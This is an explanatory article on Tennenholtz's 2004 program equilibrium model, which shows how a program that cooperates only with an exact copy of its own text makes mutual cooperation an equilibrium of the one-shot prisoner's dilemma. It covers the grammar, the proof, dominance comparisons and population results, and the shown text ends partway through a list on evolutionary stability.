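# The original program equilibrium model and the program that cooperates only with its own copy

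## Why does the one-shot prisoner's dilemma end in defection?

A program equilibrium is a stable outcome of a game in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions themselves, and each program can read the others' text before acting. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. He first applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than they need to be. His remedy was a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program.

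### The game and its only equilibrium

In the usual story, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. They can convict both of a minor offence, but they can prove the major crime only if one suspect informs on the other. Osborne (2004) gives the prison terms in the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*. If both stay quiet, each serves one year. If both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, that suspect goes free and the other serves four years. Staying quiet counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and informing counts as defecting. Each suspect chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, and cares only about her own sentence.

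Numbers can stand in for the sentences, with a higher number for a better result. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains the conventional letters for the four payoffs. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, here 3. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 2. P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1. S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector, is 0. Any game with this layout in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the argument depends only on this order, so payoffs of 100, 50, 7 and −2 would work equally well for it.

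Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and used it in an experiment in January 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. Other stories have the same structure. In Osborne's example, two firms each earn $1,000 if both charge a high price and $600 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns $1,200 and the other loses $200. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Whether a real situation is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the preferences of the people in it. Osborne points out that two partners are not in one if each would rather work hard when the other does.

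If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. One action strictly dominates another when it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other players do, and in this game defection strictly dominates cooperation for both players.

This argument does not require player 1 to know player 2's payoffs, believe that he is rational, or guess what he will do. Defection is still better if player 1 is uncertain. If player 2 cooperates with probability q, cooperation earns player 1 an average of 2q, while defection earns 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1, which is one point more for every value of q.

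A second concept, the Nash equilibrium, concerns pairs of actions. It is a combination of actions, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing her own action while the others keep theirs. Its author, the mathematician John Nash, set it out around 1950. One can find the equilibria of a small game by checking every cell:

- From mutual cooperation (2, 2), either player can switch to defection and get 3.
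- From the two cells in which one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can switch and get 1 instead of 0.
- From mutual defection (1, 1), a player who switches gets 0.

In every outcome except mutual defection, at least one player would do better by switching to defection, so mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The dilemma is that both players prefer mutual cooperation. Flood and Dresher apparently took the game as a counterexample to the idea that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

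People do not always play as the theory predicts. Osborne reports two experiments with very low stakes in which between 50 and 94 per cent of subjects defected, and a later one in which 78 per cent defected in the last ten of twenty rounds against changing opponents. When subjects could talk face to face, the defection rate fell to between 29 and 70 per cent. Osborne regards this evidence as inconclusive because none of the experiments was designed carefully enough to give subjects the preferences that the game assumes. For example, a student who cooperates because she would feel bad about cheating a stranger has payoffs other than 3, 2, 1 and 0. The dominance argument is about players who do have those payoffs, and it holds for them.

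### Why repetition helps

Cooperation becomes possible when the same two players expect to meet again, because each can then answer a defection today with a defection tomorrow. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ. A player might use the "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* give the calculation for the payoffs used here. Against a grim trigger, steady cooperation earns 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). Defection earns 3 once and at most 1 in every later round, for a total of at most 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. For example, the totals for cooperation and defection are 20 and 12 when δ is 0.9, and 2.5 and 3.25 when δ is 0.2. In a one-shot game δ is 0, so the defector loses nothing in later rounds and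 earns 3 instead of 2.

Repetition has to be open-ended to sustain cooperation. If both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, they both defect in the tenth, as they would in a single game. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument assumes a great deal about what the players know of each other's rationality, and that people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of unknown length until the last few rounds. The argument for defecting in a single round doesn't depend on those assumptions.

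### "I will cooperate if you will"

A grim trigger strategy cooperates as long as the other player has cooperated so far. This condition depends on past moves, so a player knows whether it holds when she has to act. In a single play, many people's first thought is a similar condition, some version of "I will cooperate if you will", but it would have to depend on what the other player is doing now.

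In the ordinary game, a player cannot make her choice depend on the other player's. An action can be a plan with conditions, such as Osborne's example of an instruction to buy 100 shares if a company's stock falls below $10. But a plan can depend only on what the player will be able to observe, and neither player observes the other's choice before making her own.

If the players move in turn, one player's choice can depend on the other's. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. The farmer who acts second can now adopt the rule "do what the other did", but has no reason to follow it. If the first to act cooperates, the second gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by returning the favour. If the first defects, the second gets 1 by defecting and 0 by helping. The second therefore defects in both cases,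 the first foresees this, and in Hume's telling both lose their harvests.

The other way is to keep the moves simultaneous but suppose that each player can see what the other intends and respond to it. The philosopher David Gauthier called this transparency. A player now chooses a rule instead of an action, and there are four simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player, and do the opposite. The next table shows the outcomes in which both players follow their rules, with C for cooperation, D for defection and player 1's action first.

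| | Always C | Always D | Copy | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| Always D | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, C |
| Copy | C, C | D, D | C, C or D, D | none |
| Opposite | D, C | C, D | none | C, D or D, C |

If at least one player has an unconditional rule, that player's action is fixed and the other responds to it. In the four cells at the lower right, both rules are conditional, and they don't determine a single outcome. If both players copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy both rules. If player 1 copies and player 2 does the opposite, no outcome satisfies both rules, because player 1's action would have to both match player 2's and differ from it. A game must assign one outcome to every combination of moves, because otherwise we can't compare payoffs to see whether a player would gain by switching. The copying rule, "I will cooperate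 if you will," fails this requirement in the case that matters, when two willing cooperators meet.

The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided the problem by ranking conditional strategies in levels, so that each strategy could respond only to those below it. Even then, a player who sees her opponent's intention may have no reason to expect him to carry it out if he would do better by ignoring it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

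### Rubinstein's three reasons

In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Ariel Rubinstein (1998) compared three reasons a player might give for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The reasons sound alike, but only one justifies cooperating.

The player may say that she follows the copying rule, cooperating if and only if her opponent does. Rubinstein objects that this rule is not an algorithm, a procedure that can be followed step by step to an answer, and that it does not determine a single action when the opponent uses it too.

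A player may say that she cooperates because her opponent will defect if she does not, which assumes that his choice depends on hers. Rubinstein objects that each player would have to know the other's intentions, while those intentions depend on what the player does. The psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport tried to justify the assumption in 1966, with an argument that J. V. Howard (1988) restates. Two rational people in the same position will reason alike, so they will either both defect and get 1 each or both cooperate and get 2 each. The standard reply is that reasoning alike gives neither player any influence over the other, so defecting adds a point whatever the opponent is going to do, even if the opponent is a perfect replica. Philosophers still defend both positions after so long that the argument is a poor basis for a definition.

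The remaining reason is "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me." Rubinstein finds nothing illogical in it. The condition depends on what the opponent is rather than what he will do, so a player can check it before anyone acts, which avoids the circularity of the copying rule. If two players follow this rule and count as alike because they do, both cooperate, and there is no second solution in which both defect. If the opponent is of another kind, the player defects, whatever the opponent plans to do.

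Whether the players can cooperate then depends on what "like" means, and most everyday meanings do not support cooperation. Suppose it meant that the two players went to the same school. Each would know that the condition holds, but also that she could defect, collect 3 instead of 2, and still be a former schoolmate, so defection would still dominate. To support cooperation, the likeness has to be one that a player loses by becoming a defector, so it has to include how the player chooses.

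"Is like me" is harder to define than it sounds. Rubinstein borrows an image from the economist Ken Binmore, in which players wear their "type", meaning a complete mode of behaviour, written on their foreheads. A type must determine how the player treats opponents of every type, including her own. No list of types can contain a type for each way of responding to the list, because there are always more ways to respond than types. With n types, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign C or D to them, so three types allow eight patterns and ten allow 1,024. The same holds for infinite collections. An exact version of "is like me" therefore needs a more modest kind of description, one that the opponent can read before either player acts and that a player cannot keep while secretly changing the rule behind it.

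## How does the 2004 model make programs into strategies?

The text of a computer program can provide the description that "is like me" requires, as long as the player has to act through her program. Tennenholtz built his model on this idea but presented the model as a problem of internet commerce.

### From bidding agents to readable programs

Game theorists studying internet auctions had concentrated on matters such as the structure of the communication network. Tennenholtz thought they had given too little attention to the fact that programs were taking part. His example was the software agent, a program that acts on behalf of a user. The best-known agents of the time were eBay's bidding proxies. eBay's *Automatic bidding* explains that a buyer enters the most she is willing to pay, and the site then bids for her in increments, just enough to keep her in the lead, up to her limit.

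A bidding agent responds to other people's bids. Tennenholtz asked what would change if several users' programs ran on one computer and each could refer to the others. In his disk-space version of the prisoner's dilemma, each programmer sends the computer a program that determines whether the computer opens her disk to the public. The most obvious programs name an action, DO(coop) or DO(defect). If players could submit only these, they would be playing the ordinary game, and both would defect. But a program can also contain a condition about the text of the other program.

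Researchers now often call this field open-source game theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to open-source software and describes such software as the 2004 paper's motivating example, but Tennenholtz's own examples are the auction agents and the disk space.

Tennenholtz credits the underlying idea to John von Neumann, a mathematician and a founder of game theory. The *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a design for an electronic computer, circulated under von Neumann's name in 1945. Tennenholtz finds in it the dual role of computer programs. A program is a set of instructions for the computer to carry out, and it is also a file that any program can read and compare with other files. The clique program, which cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise,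 uses both roles because one of its instructions is to compare the two programs as files.

This is a modern way of putting what von Neumann wrote. Haigh, Priestley and Rope point out in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that the word "program" never appears in the 1945 report. Von Neumann wrote of "code", and he proposed, rather tentatively, to keep code and data in the same memory to simplify the machine. Each word of memory carried a mark that showed whether it held an instruction or data, and a running program could change only the address part of an instruction. Historians also dispute how much of the design was von Neumann's own, since J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who designed an earlier computer called ENIAC, had contributed at least some of the ideas. None of this affects the model, which needs only a computer that can read a program as text.

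### The program game

The model starts from a base game, an ordinary game with players numbered 1 to n. Each player i has a finite set of actions, Sᵢ, and a payoff function, Uᵢ, which assigns her a payoff for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, n is 2.

In the program game, each player's strategy is a program that reads the other programs and then selects an action in the base game. Tennenholtz writes PROGᵢ(G) for the set of programs that player i may submit when the base game is G. A program profile p = (p₁, …, pₙ) contains one program for each player. Running all of them produces a probability distribution over the combinations of actions in the base game, and Uᵢ(p) is player i's expected payoff under this distribution. If player 1 submits DO(coop) and player 2 submits DO(defect), player 1 is certain to cooperate and player 2 to defect, so U₁(p) = 0 and U₂(p) = 3.

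The profile p is a program equilibrium if no player i has another program pᵢ′ for which

Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁, pᵢ′, pᵢ₊₁, …, pₙ) > Uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ).

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Duclaux and colleagues still use this definition. When a player considers a change in the base game, the opponent's action is fixed, whereas in the program game only the opponent's program text is fixed. The action that the text produces may change, because it can depend on what the player submits.

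A play of the program game goes as follows:

1. The players agree on a programming language, and each submits a program without having seen the others.
2. The computer gives every program access to all the submitted texts, including its own.
3. Each program makes whatever comparisons its conditions require and selects an action.
4. The selected actions take effect in parallel, as in any one-shot game, and the players receive the payoffs of the base game.

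The players still choose simultaneously, because only their programs read one another. The model also avoids the circularity of "I will cooperate if you will." Each program's conditions concern the programs' texts, which nobody can change once the computer starts to evaluate them, so neither program has to wait for the other's result.

In *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) express the same structure by treating a player's program as a function that takes n texts, one for each player, and returns an action. They distinguish a program's text from the function it defines, since many texts can define the same function. Tennenholtz's programs use syntactic comparison, which checks whether two texts are the same string of symbols without examining what the programs do.

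### The programming language

The players' strategies in the program game are programs, so defining the set of strategies requires specifying which programs are allowed. Tennenholtz does this in an appendix with a formal grammar, a list of rules that generates the text of every allowed program. The language is small, and he notes that any ordinary programming language has similar constructs.

| Element | Meaning |
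|---|---|
| DO(x, y) | Take the base game's first action with probability x and its second with probability y, then halt |
| IF … THEN … ELSE … | Carry out one of two pieces of program, depending on a condition |
| =, ≠ | The only tests that a condition can contain |
| P1, …, Pn | The texts of the programs that players 1 to n submitted |
| MY PROGRAM | The text of the program in which the term occurs |
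| MY INDEX | The number of the player who submitted that program |
| X(i, j) := … | Store an action in the variable X(i, j) |
| STOP | End the program |

In the prisoner's dilemma, DO(1, 0) means "cooperate" and DO(0, 1) means "defect". STOP is there only for clarity, because a program halts anyway once it has carried out a DO. The clique program takes three lines:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0);
ELSE DO(0, 1);
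STOP;
```

Both players write the condition as "P1 = P2". The names P1 and P2 mean the same thing whichever player uses them, so both players can submit the same text. If player 1 instead wrote "MY PROGRAM = P2" and player 2 wrote "MY PROGRAM = P1", they would be expressing the same idea, but their texts would differ by one character and both programs would defect.

MY INDEX does the opposite by letting one text produce different actions for different players. For example, "IF MY INDEX = 1 THEN DO(1, 0) ELSE DO(0, 1)" cooperates when player 1 submits it and defects when player 2 does. This helps in games where the players have different roles. The variables then label the actions that a longer program needs. Tennenholtz's own program for games with n players contains terms such as X(1, MY INDEX), although his grammar allows only integers inside the brackets. This slip is harmless because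 a series of IF statements about MY INDEX would have the same effect.

MY PROGRAM and the comparison of whole texts are built into this language, so a player does not have to work out how a program could obtain its own text. Oesterheld (2022) observes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the model could do without this convenience, because a program can be written to reproduce its own text.

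### What a program can find out about its opponent

The grammar also limits what the programs can do. An assignment can put only an action into a variable, so a program cannot store another program's text or any part of it. No command searches a text or counts its symbols. DO accepts only an action or a variable, so a program cannot run its opponent to see what the opponent would do.

A program in Tennenholtz's language can't quote a program text. Its conditions can refer only to the submitted texts, by the names P1 to Pn and MY PROGRAM, and can only compare two of them to see whether they are the same, so one can't write "if the opponent's program is DO(0, 1), then defect". *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) summarizes the 2004 result using a pair of programs, each of which checks whether the opponent's program is the other member of the pair. Tennenholtz's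 grammar can't express that check, because each program would have to contain a description of another program's text.

With two players, this leaves a program very little to respond to. Consider any program that player 1 submits:

- MY INDEX is always 1, and MY PROGRAM is always P1, so neither term adds any information about the opponent.
- A variable contains an action that the program itself has put there, so its content depends only on which branches the program has already taken.
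- The grammar permits comparisons between different kinds of thing, such as a program text and an action, but these can never match.
- The comparison P1 = P2 does depend on the opponent, and it has two possible answers.

Every program that player 1 can submit, however long, therefore comes down to one action for "same text" and one action for "different text". The same holds for player 2. If we leave probabilities aside, a program in a given seat can behave in only four ways:

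| Example of a text | Against an identical text | Against any other text |
|---|---|---|
| DO(1, 0) | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| DO(0, 1) | Defects | Defects |
| IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0) ELSE DO(0, 1) | Cooperates | Defects |
| IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(0, 1) ELSE DO(1, 0) | Defects | Cooperates |

The second row shows the always-defect program in its shortest form, and the third shows the clique program. The clique program defects against any opponent whose text differs from its own, so it treats an opponent that would always cooperate the same as one that would always defect.

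Every pair of these programs has exactly one outcome, which was not true of the rules "copy the other player" and "do the opposite". The last program in the table is the closest the language allows to "do the opposite". It defects against a copy of itself and cooperates with any program whose text differs.

The language's limits also explain how the model avoids Rubinstein's counting problem, which is that no list of types can include every way of responding to the types on the list. Tennenholtz's language allows an unlimited number of texts, but not every way of responding to them. In a two-player game, a program can single out only its own text for special treatment.

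Comparing texts gives a program slightly more information when there are more players. With three players, there are five possible results: all three texts match, only one of the three possible pairs matches, or all three differ. Player 1's program can then respond to whether players 2 and 3 submitted the same text, even if its own is different, but not to what that text contains.

### Programs that never finish and programs that are invalid

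A program in this language always halts because it has no loops and no way of jumping back, so the computer reaches each instruction at most once. Fortnow explains that the restriction is meant to prevent an infinite regress in which each program simulates the other and neither halts. Banning loops would not be enough by itself. If the language had a command for running the opponent's program, two loop-free programs that both began with that command would never finish. The language also lacks that command, so the regress cannot occur.

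A program can halt without selecting an action. For example, the grammar permits an empty program and a program that consists only of STOP. Tennenholtz therefore also requires a program to determine a valid action whatever the other players submit. This is easy to check in his language by following every branch to make sure that it leads to a DO and that any variable in the DO has a value by then.

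He suggests the same requirement for other languages and describes it as a straightforward way to deal with halting. It is straightforward to state, but in a language as powerful as the ones that programmers normally use, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program satisfies it. Later versions of the model handle the problem in several ways:

- Fortnow admits any program that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can run. He multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps her program took and δ is slightly less than 1. If δ is 1 − 10⁻¹², a million steps cost about a millionth of the payoff. A player whose program never halts gets zero.
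- Oesterheld assumes either that all programs halt or that a program which fails to halt counts as having chosen a default action, such as defection.
- Duclaux and colleagues put the condition on the whole set of permitted programs, which must be "mutually halting": each program in the set halts when it receives any program in the set as input.

Tennenholtz also provides for invalid programs, which the computer does not run. If any player submits one, that player receives a highly negative payoff, and every player who submitted a valid program receives a highly positive one. In the prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs range from 0 to 3, these could be −1 and 4. Submitting an invalid program is then strictly dominated, because it always yields −1, while a valid program yields at least 0 if the opponent's program is valid and 4 if it is not. The possibility of invalid programs therefore leaves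 the equilibria unchanged.

The formula in the paper's manuscript, Uᵢ(p) > Uᵢ(s), does not match this description. Here p is a profile in which player i's program is invalid, and s is any combination of actions in the base game. Taken literally, the formula would give a player a higher payoff for an invalid program than for any outcome of the base game, so everyone would want to submit one. The inequality for player i should evidently be Uᵢ(p) < Uᵢ(s). The inequality for the players with valid programs is in the correct direction.

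### Programs that randomise

The two numbers in DO(x, y) are probabilities, so a program can select a mixed strategy, in which chance determines the action. Suppose player 1 submits DO(0.5, 0.5) and player 2 submits DO(0, 1). Player 1 then cooperates with probability 0.5, and player 2 is certain to defect. Player 1's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and player 2's is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

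Each program makes its random choice independently, even if the texts are identical, so the two programs cannot coordinate when they cooperate. If both players submit DO(0.5, 0.5), each of the four outcomes in the payoff table has a probability of one quarter, and each player's expected payoff is (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5.

In the 2004 model, programs can act randomly but, as Fortnow notes, players cannot choose their programs at random. Fortnow's own model instead lets players randomise over programs and requires the programs to be deterministic. Duclaux and colleagues also let players randomise over programs, in what they call a mixed program equilibrium.

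Tennenholtz's grammar describes an action as a tuple of real numbers, but he acknowledges in a footnote that a finite text on a real computer cannot represent every real number exactly. A machine that stores k binary digits can represent a probability to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ. With k = 8, the available probabilities are multiples of 1/256, and the closest to one third is 85/256, or about 0.332. This imprecision matters for equilibria that depend on exact probabilities, but the clique program uses only 0 and 1, so it works on any machine.

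### What the shared computer enforces

The computer runs the players' programs, supplies the correct texts for P1 to Pn, and rejects invalid programs. It does not recommend a program, and it has no rule against defection. If both players submit the always-defect program, the computer runs both and both players defect. Any penalty for defecting has to come from a program that another player submitted.

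Tennenholtz accepts that one could view the computer as a mediator, but he distinguishes his model from earlier work on devices that help players communicate and coordinate. In program equilibrium, the players interact because one player's program carries out computations about the others.

He adds that the computer need not have the authority to carry out the actions. It might only run the programs that determine which actions the players take. In the disk-space example, the computer could do both, because a computer can open a disk. In the story of the two prisoners, someone else would have to make sure that a suspect whose program selected silence did not talk.

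The model does not specify who would do this, but it assumes that the selected actions take place. The payoff Uᵢ(p) depends only on what the programs select, so a player cannot submit the clique program, let the opponent's copy read it, and then defect by hand. If players could do that, each would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting while the other cooperated, which would restore the original dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat programs as commitment devices, like company bylaws and government constitutions. For a bylaw to work as a program does, the other party must be able to read the version actually in force, and the company must be unable to depart from it afterwards.

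## Why can neither player gain by changing program?

Tennenholtz's main result about the prisoner's dilemma, Theorem 1, is that the game has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. He proves it with two copies of the clique program, "IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE DO(0, 1)".

### The proof

The proof has to show that two copies of this program cooperate and that neither player could earn more with any other program.

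1. Suppose both players submit the clique program. P1 and P2 are the same string, so the condition P1 = P2 is true in both programs. Both carry out DO(1, 0), which means that they cooperate, and each player gets R, here 2.
2. Now suppose player 2 keeps the clique program and player 1 submits a different one. A different program has a different text, so P1 = P2 is false. Player 2's program carries out DO(0, 1) and is certain to defect.
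3. Player 1's new program cooperates with some probability x, which may be 0 or 1. Against a certain defector, cooperating earns S = 0 and defecting earns P = 1, so her expected payoff is 0 × x + 1 × (1 − x) = 1 − x. This is at most 1, and she had 2 before.
4. The clique program has the same text and the same effect in either seat, so the argument also holds with the players swapped.

This proof doesn't use the temptation payoff T, so two clique programs would still be an equilibrium if defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff of 101 instead of 3. Cooperation in the repeated game does depend on T, because two grim triggers sustain it only if the probability δ of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is 1/2 when T is 3 and 0.99 when T is 101.

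The proof also assumes nothing about player 1's new program except that its text is different, so a cleverer program would not help her. In a more powerful language, her program could simulate player 2's and predict that it will defect, but player 2's program would still defect. The forum post *loebian cooperation version 2* uses the same argument for a game in which players may submit any program that reads the other's source code and returns C or D.

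### What each deviation earns

The next table shows what player 1 gets from several programs if player 2 keeps the clique program. Player 2 defects in every row because the two programs' texts differ.

| Player 1 submits | Her program's action | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DO(0, 1), always defect | Defects | 1 |
| DO(1, 0), always cooperate | Cooperates | 0 |
| DO(0.5, 0.5), randomise | Either, with equal probability | 0.5 |
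| IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(0, 1) ELSE DO(1, 0) | Cooperates | 0 |
| The clique program with "P2 = P1" for "P1 = P2" | Defects | 1 |

The program in the last row differs from the clique program only in the order of two names. They are functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every input, since P2 equals P1 exactly when P1 equals P2. But their texts differ, so each defects against the other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to a copy of the program, which doesn't change what the copy does but makes the original defect against it.

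When both players submit the clique program, each gets 2, and a player who submits any other text instead gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who changes strategy alone ends up worse off. It also meets both definitions of program equilibrium. Tennenholtz's definition requires only that no change brings a gain, while the narrower one in the 2016 paper requires that replacing either program lowers that player's payoff.

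The equilibrium is strict only because the programs compare texts. Suppose player 2's program responded to what player 1's program does, whatever its text. Player 1 could then add a redundant instruction to her program and get the same payoff, so the equilibrium would not be strict. With the clique program, the same change lowers her payoff by one point, which is a problem for players who want to cooperate but have not agreed on a text.

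In some later versions of the model, a player can also choose her program at random. If player 1 submits the clique program with probability q and another program otherwise, she earns at most 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. She therefore earns at most 1.9 when q = 0.9, and can earn 2 only when q = 1.

### Why no deviator collects the temptation payoff

To get 3, player 1 would have to defect while player 2 cooperates. But player 2's clique program cooperates only if player 1 has submitted the same text, in which case player 1 cooperates too. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and notes that the clique program has this property.

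J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) compares the program to the "green-beard effect" in biology. A single gene might give its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also make them help anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but without the helpfulness could take help and give none. In Howard's model the label is the gene itself, so no such mutant is possible. A player who changes how her program behaves also changes the text that her opponent's program reads.

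Matching texts do not guarantee cooperation if they contain MY INDEX, as in this example:

```
IF MY INDEX = 1 THEN DO(0, 1)
ELSE IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0)
ELSE DO(0, 1)
```

If both players submit this text, player 1 defects and gets 3, while player 2 cooperates and gets 0. Player 2 could get 1 by submitting the always-defect program, so the pair is not an equilibrium. This can't happen with the clique program, because its text does not mention MY INDEX and two copies always take the same action.

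### Three programs compared

The economist Mikio Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds the clique program to the ordinary game as a third strategy. Nakayama's payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, but the results depend only on their order. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the table is:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Clique |
|---|---|---|---|
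| Always cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Always defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Clique | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells at the upper left are the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The equilibria can be found from each player's best replies. Player 1's best reply to each of player 2's programs has the highest first number in that column. Always-defect and the clique program both earn 3 against always-cooperate, and both earn 1 against always-defect. The clique program is the only best reply to itself, earning 2. The same is true for player 2, so the programs are best replies to each other in exactly two cells, the one where both players choose always-defect and the one where both choose the clique program.

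Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium. If player 2 submits the always-defect program, player 1 can't get more than 1, whatever she submits. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises becomes a program equilibrium when each action is replaced with a program that always selects it. These programs ignore what they read, so a player who changes her program faces the same actions as before. The program game only adds equilibria to the prisoner's dilemma, and Theorem 1 does not imply that players will reach the cooperative one.

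The two equilibria differ in whether a player can switch programs without lowering her payoff. Suppose both players have submitted the always-defect program. If player 1 switches to the clique program, she still gets 1, and player 2 can then raise his own payoff from 1 to 2 by submitting the clique program as well. If both players have instead submitted the clique program, the first to switch immediately loses a point.

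### Is the clique program always at least as good as defection?

Besides equilibrium and dominance, Howard lists a third argument for defecting in the ordinary game, which is that defection guarantees a payoff of at least 1 while cooperation might yield 0. None of these arguments is a reason to prefer the always-defect program to the clique program.

The argument from equilibrium no longer supports only defection, because there are now two equilibria. The clique program and the always-defect program also guarantee the same minimum payoff, P = 1. When the clique program cooperates, so does its opponent, and the player gets 2. When it defects, she gets 3 or 1, depending on whether the opponent cooperates or defects.

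Against the three programs in the table, the clique program now weakly dominates always-defect, which means it never earns less and earns more in at least one case. The clique program earns 3, 1 and 2, while always-defect earns 3, 1 and 1.

The same holds in the whole of Tennenholtz's language, which contains an unlimited number of texts. Suppose player 1 is choosing between the clique program and DO(0, 1), the shortest always-defect program. Player 2 may submit any valid program:

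- If he submits the clique program, she gets 2 with the clique program and 1 with DO(0, 1).
- If he submits DO(0, 1), she gets 1 with either.
- If he submits anything else, his text matches neither of hers, so his program behaves the same way in both cases. Both of her programs defect, and she gets the same payoff.

The comparison requires a text that defects whichever player submits it, as DO(0, 1) does. The program with MY INDEX in the previous example also defects whenever player 1 submits it, but the clique program does not dominate it. If player 2 submits the MY INDEX program, player 1 gets 3 by submitting it too and only 1 by submitting the clique program.

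Weak dominance also depends on the language's inability to quote a text. In most programming languages, player 2 could submit a program that cooperates only with the exact text of the always-defect program:

```
IF P1 = "DO(0, 1)" THEN DO(1, 0)
ELSE DO(0, 1)
```

Player 1's payoffs are then as follows.

| Player 1 submits | Against the clique program | Against the program that rewards "DO(0, 1)" |
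|---|---|---|
| DO(0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Clique | 2 | 1 |

Neither of player 1's programs dominates the other. In a language with quotation, no program even weakly dominates a program with a different text. For any two different texts X and Y, there is an opponent that cooperates with X and defects against everything else. X earns at least 2 against this opponent, and Y earns at most 1. Another opponent cooperates only with Y, so Y earns more than X against it.

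Barasz and colleagues also point out that no program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. One of their examples cooperates with any program it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. They do not expect to meet such opponents in practice, but they found no satisfactory way to formally define a best program while ignoring them.

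Theorem 1 still holds in a richer language. An equilibrium requires only that each program be a best reply to the program the other player actually submitted. Against the clique program, any other text still earns at most 1.

### Populations of programs

Howard also imagined a tournament to examine how well a program does in a population of many opponents. It resembles the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played each other many times and could remember earlier moves. In Howard's version, every program plays every other program once. A program can't recognise individual opponents, but it can read each opponent's code.

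Howard enters five copies of the clique program, which he calls MIRROR, and five copies of a program that always defects. Each of the ten plays nine games:

- A clique program meets four copies of itself and five defectors. It scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13.
- An always-defect program meets five clique programs and four copies of itself, and everyone defects. It scores 9 × 1 = 9.

Each clique program's four-point lead comes entirely from its four games against copies of itself. With m copies in the tournament, each finishes m − 1 points ahead of each defector, however many defectors there are. With two copies and 98 defectors, each copy scores 100 points and each defector scores 99. A single copy ties with the defectors.

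Adding programs that always cooperate does not help the defectors catch up. If five always-cooperate programs join Howard's ten programs, each clique program scores 28, each always-defect program 24 and each always-cooperate program 8. Clique programs and defectors both score 3 points against each always-cooperate program, so the gap between them stays at 4 points.

Howard also considers a small group of other programs invading a population in which every player uses the clique program. He concludes that the invaders would do badly and die off after a few generations, assuming that programs with higher scores leave more copies. For example, if five always-defect programs joined 100 clique programs, each invader would score 100 + 4 = 104 and each clique program would score 99 × 2 + 5 = 203.

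Biologists define this kind of resistance more exactly. A strategy x is evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions. It must be a best reply to itself, and if another strategy y does equally well against x, x must earn more against y than y earns against itself. Under the second condition, newcomers who do as well as the residents at first will fall behind once they begin to meet each other.

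Nakayama finds that the clique program, which he calls the self-recognition player, is the only evolutionarily stable strategy among the three in the table:

- **Always cooperate** is not a best reply to itself, because a defector gets 3 against it instead of 2.
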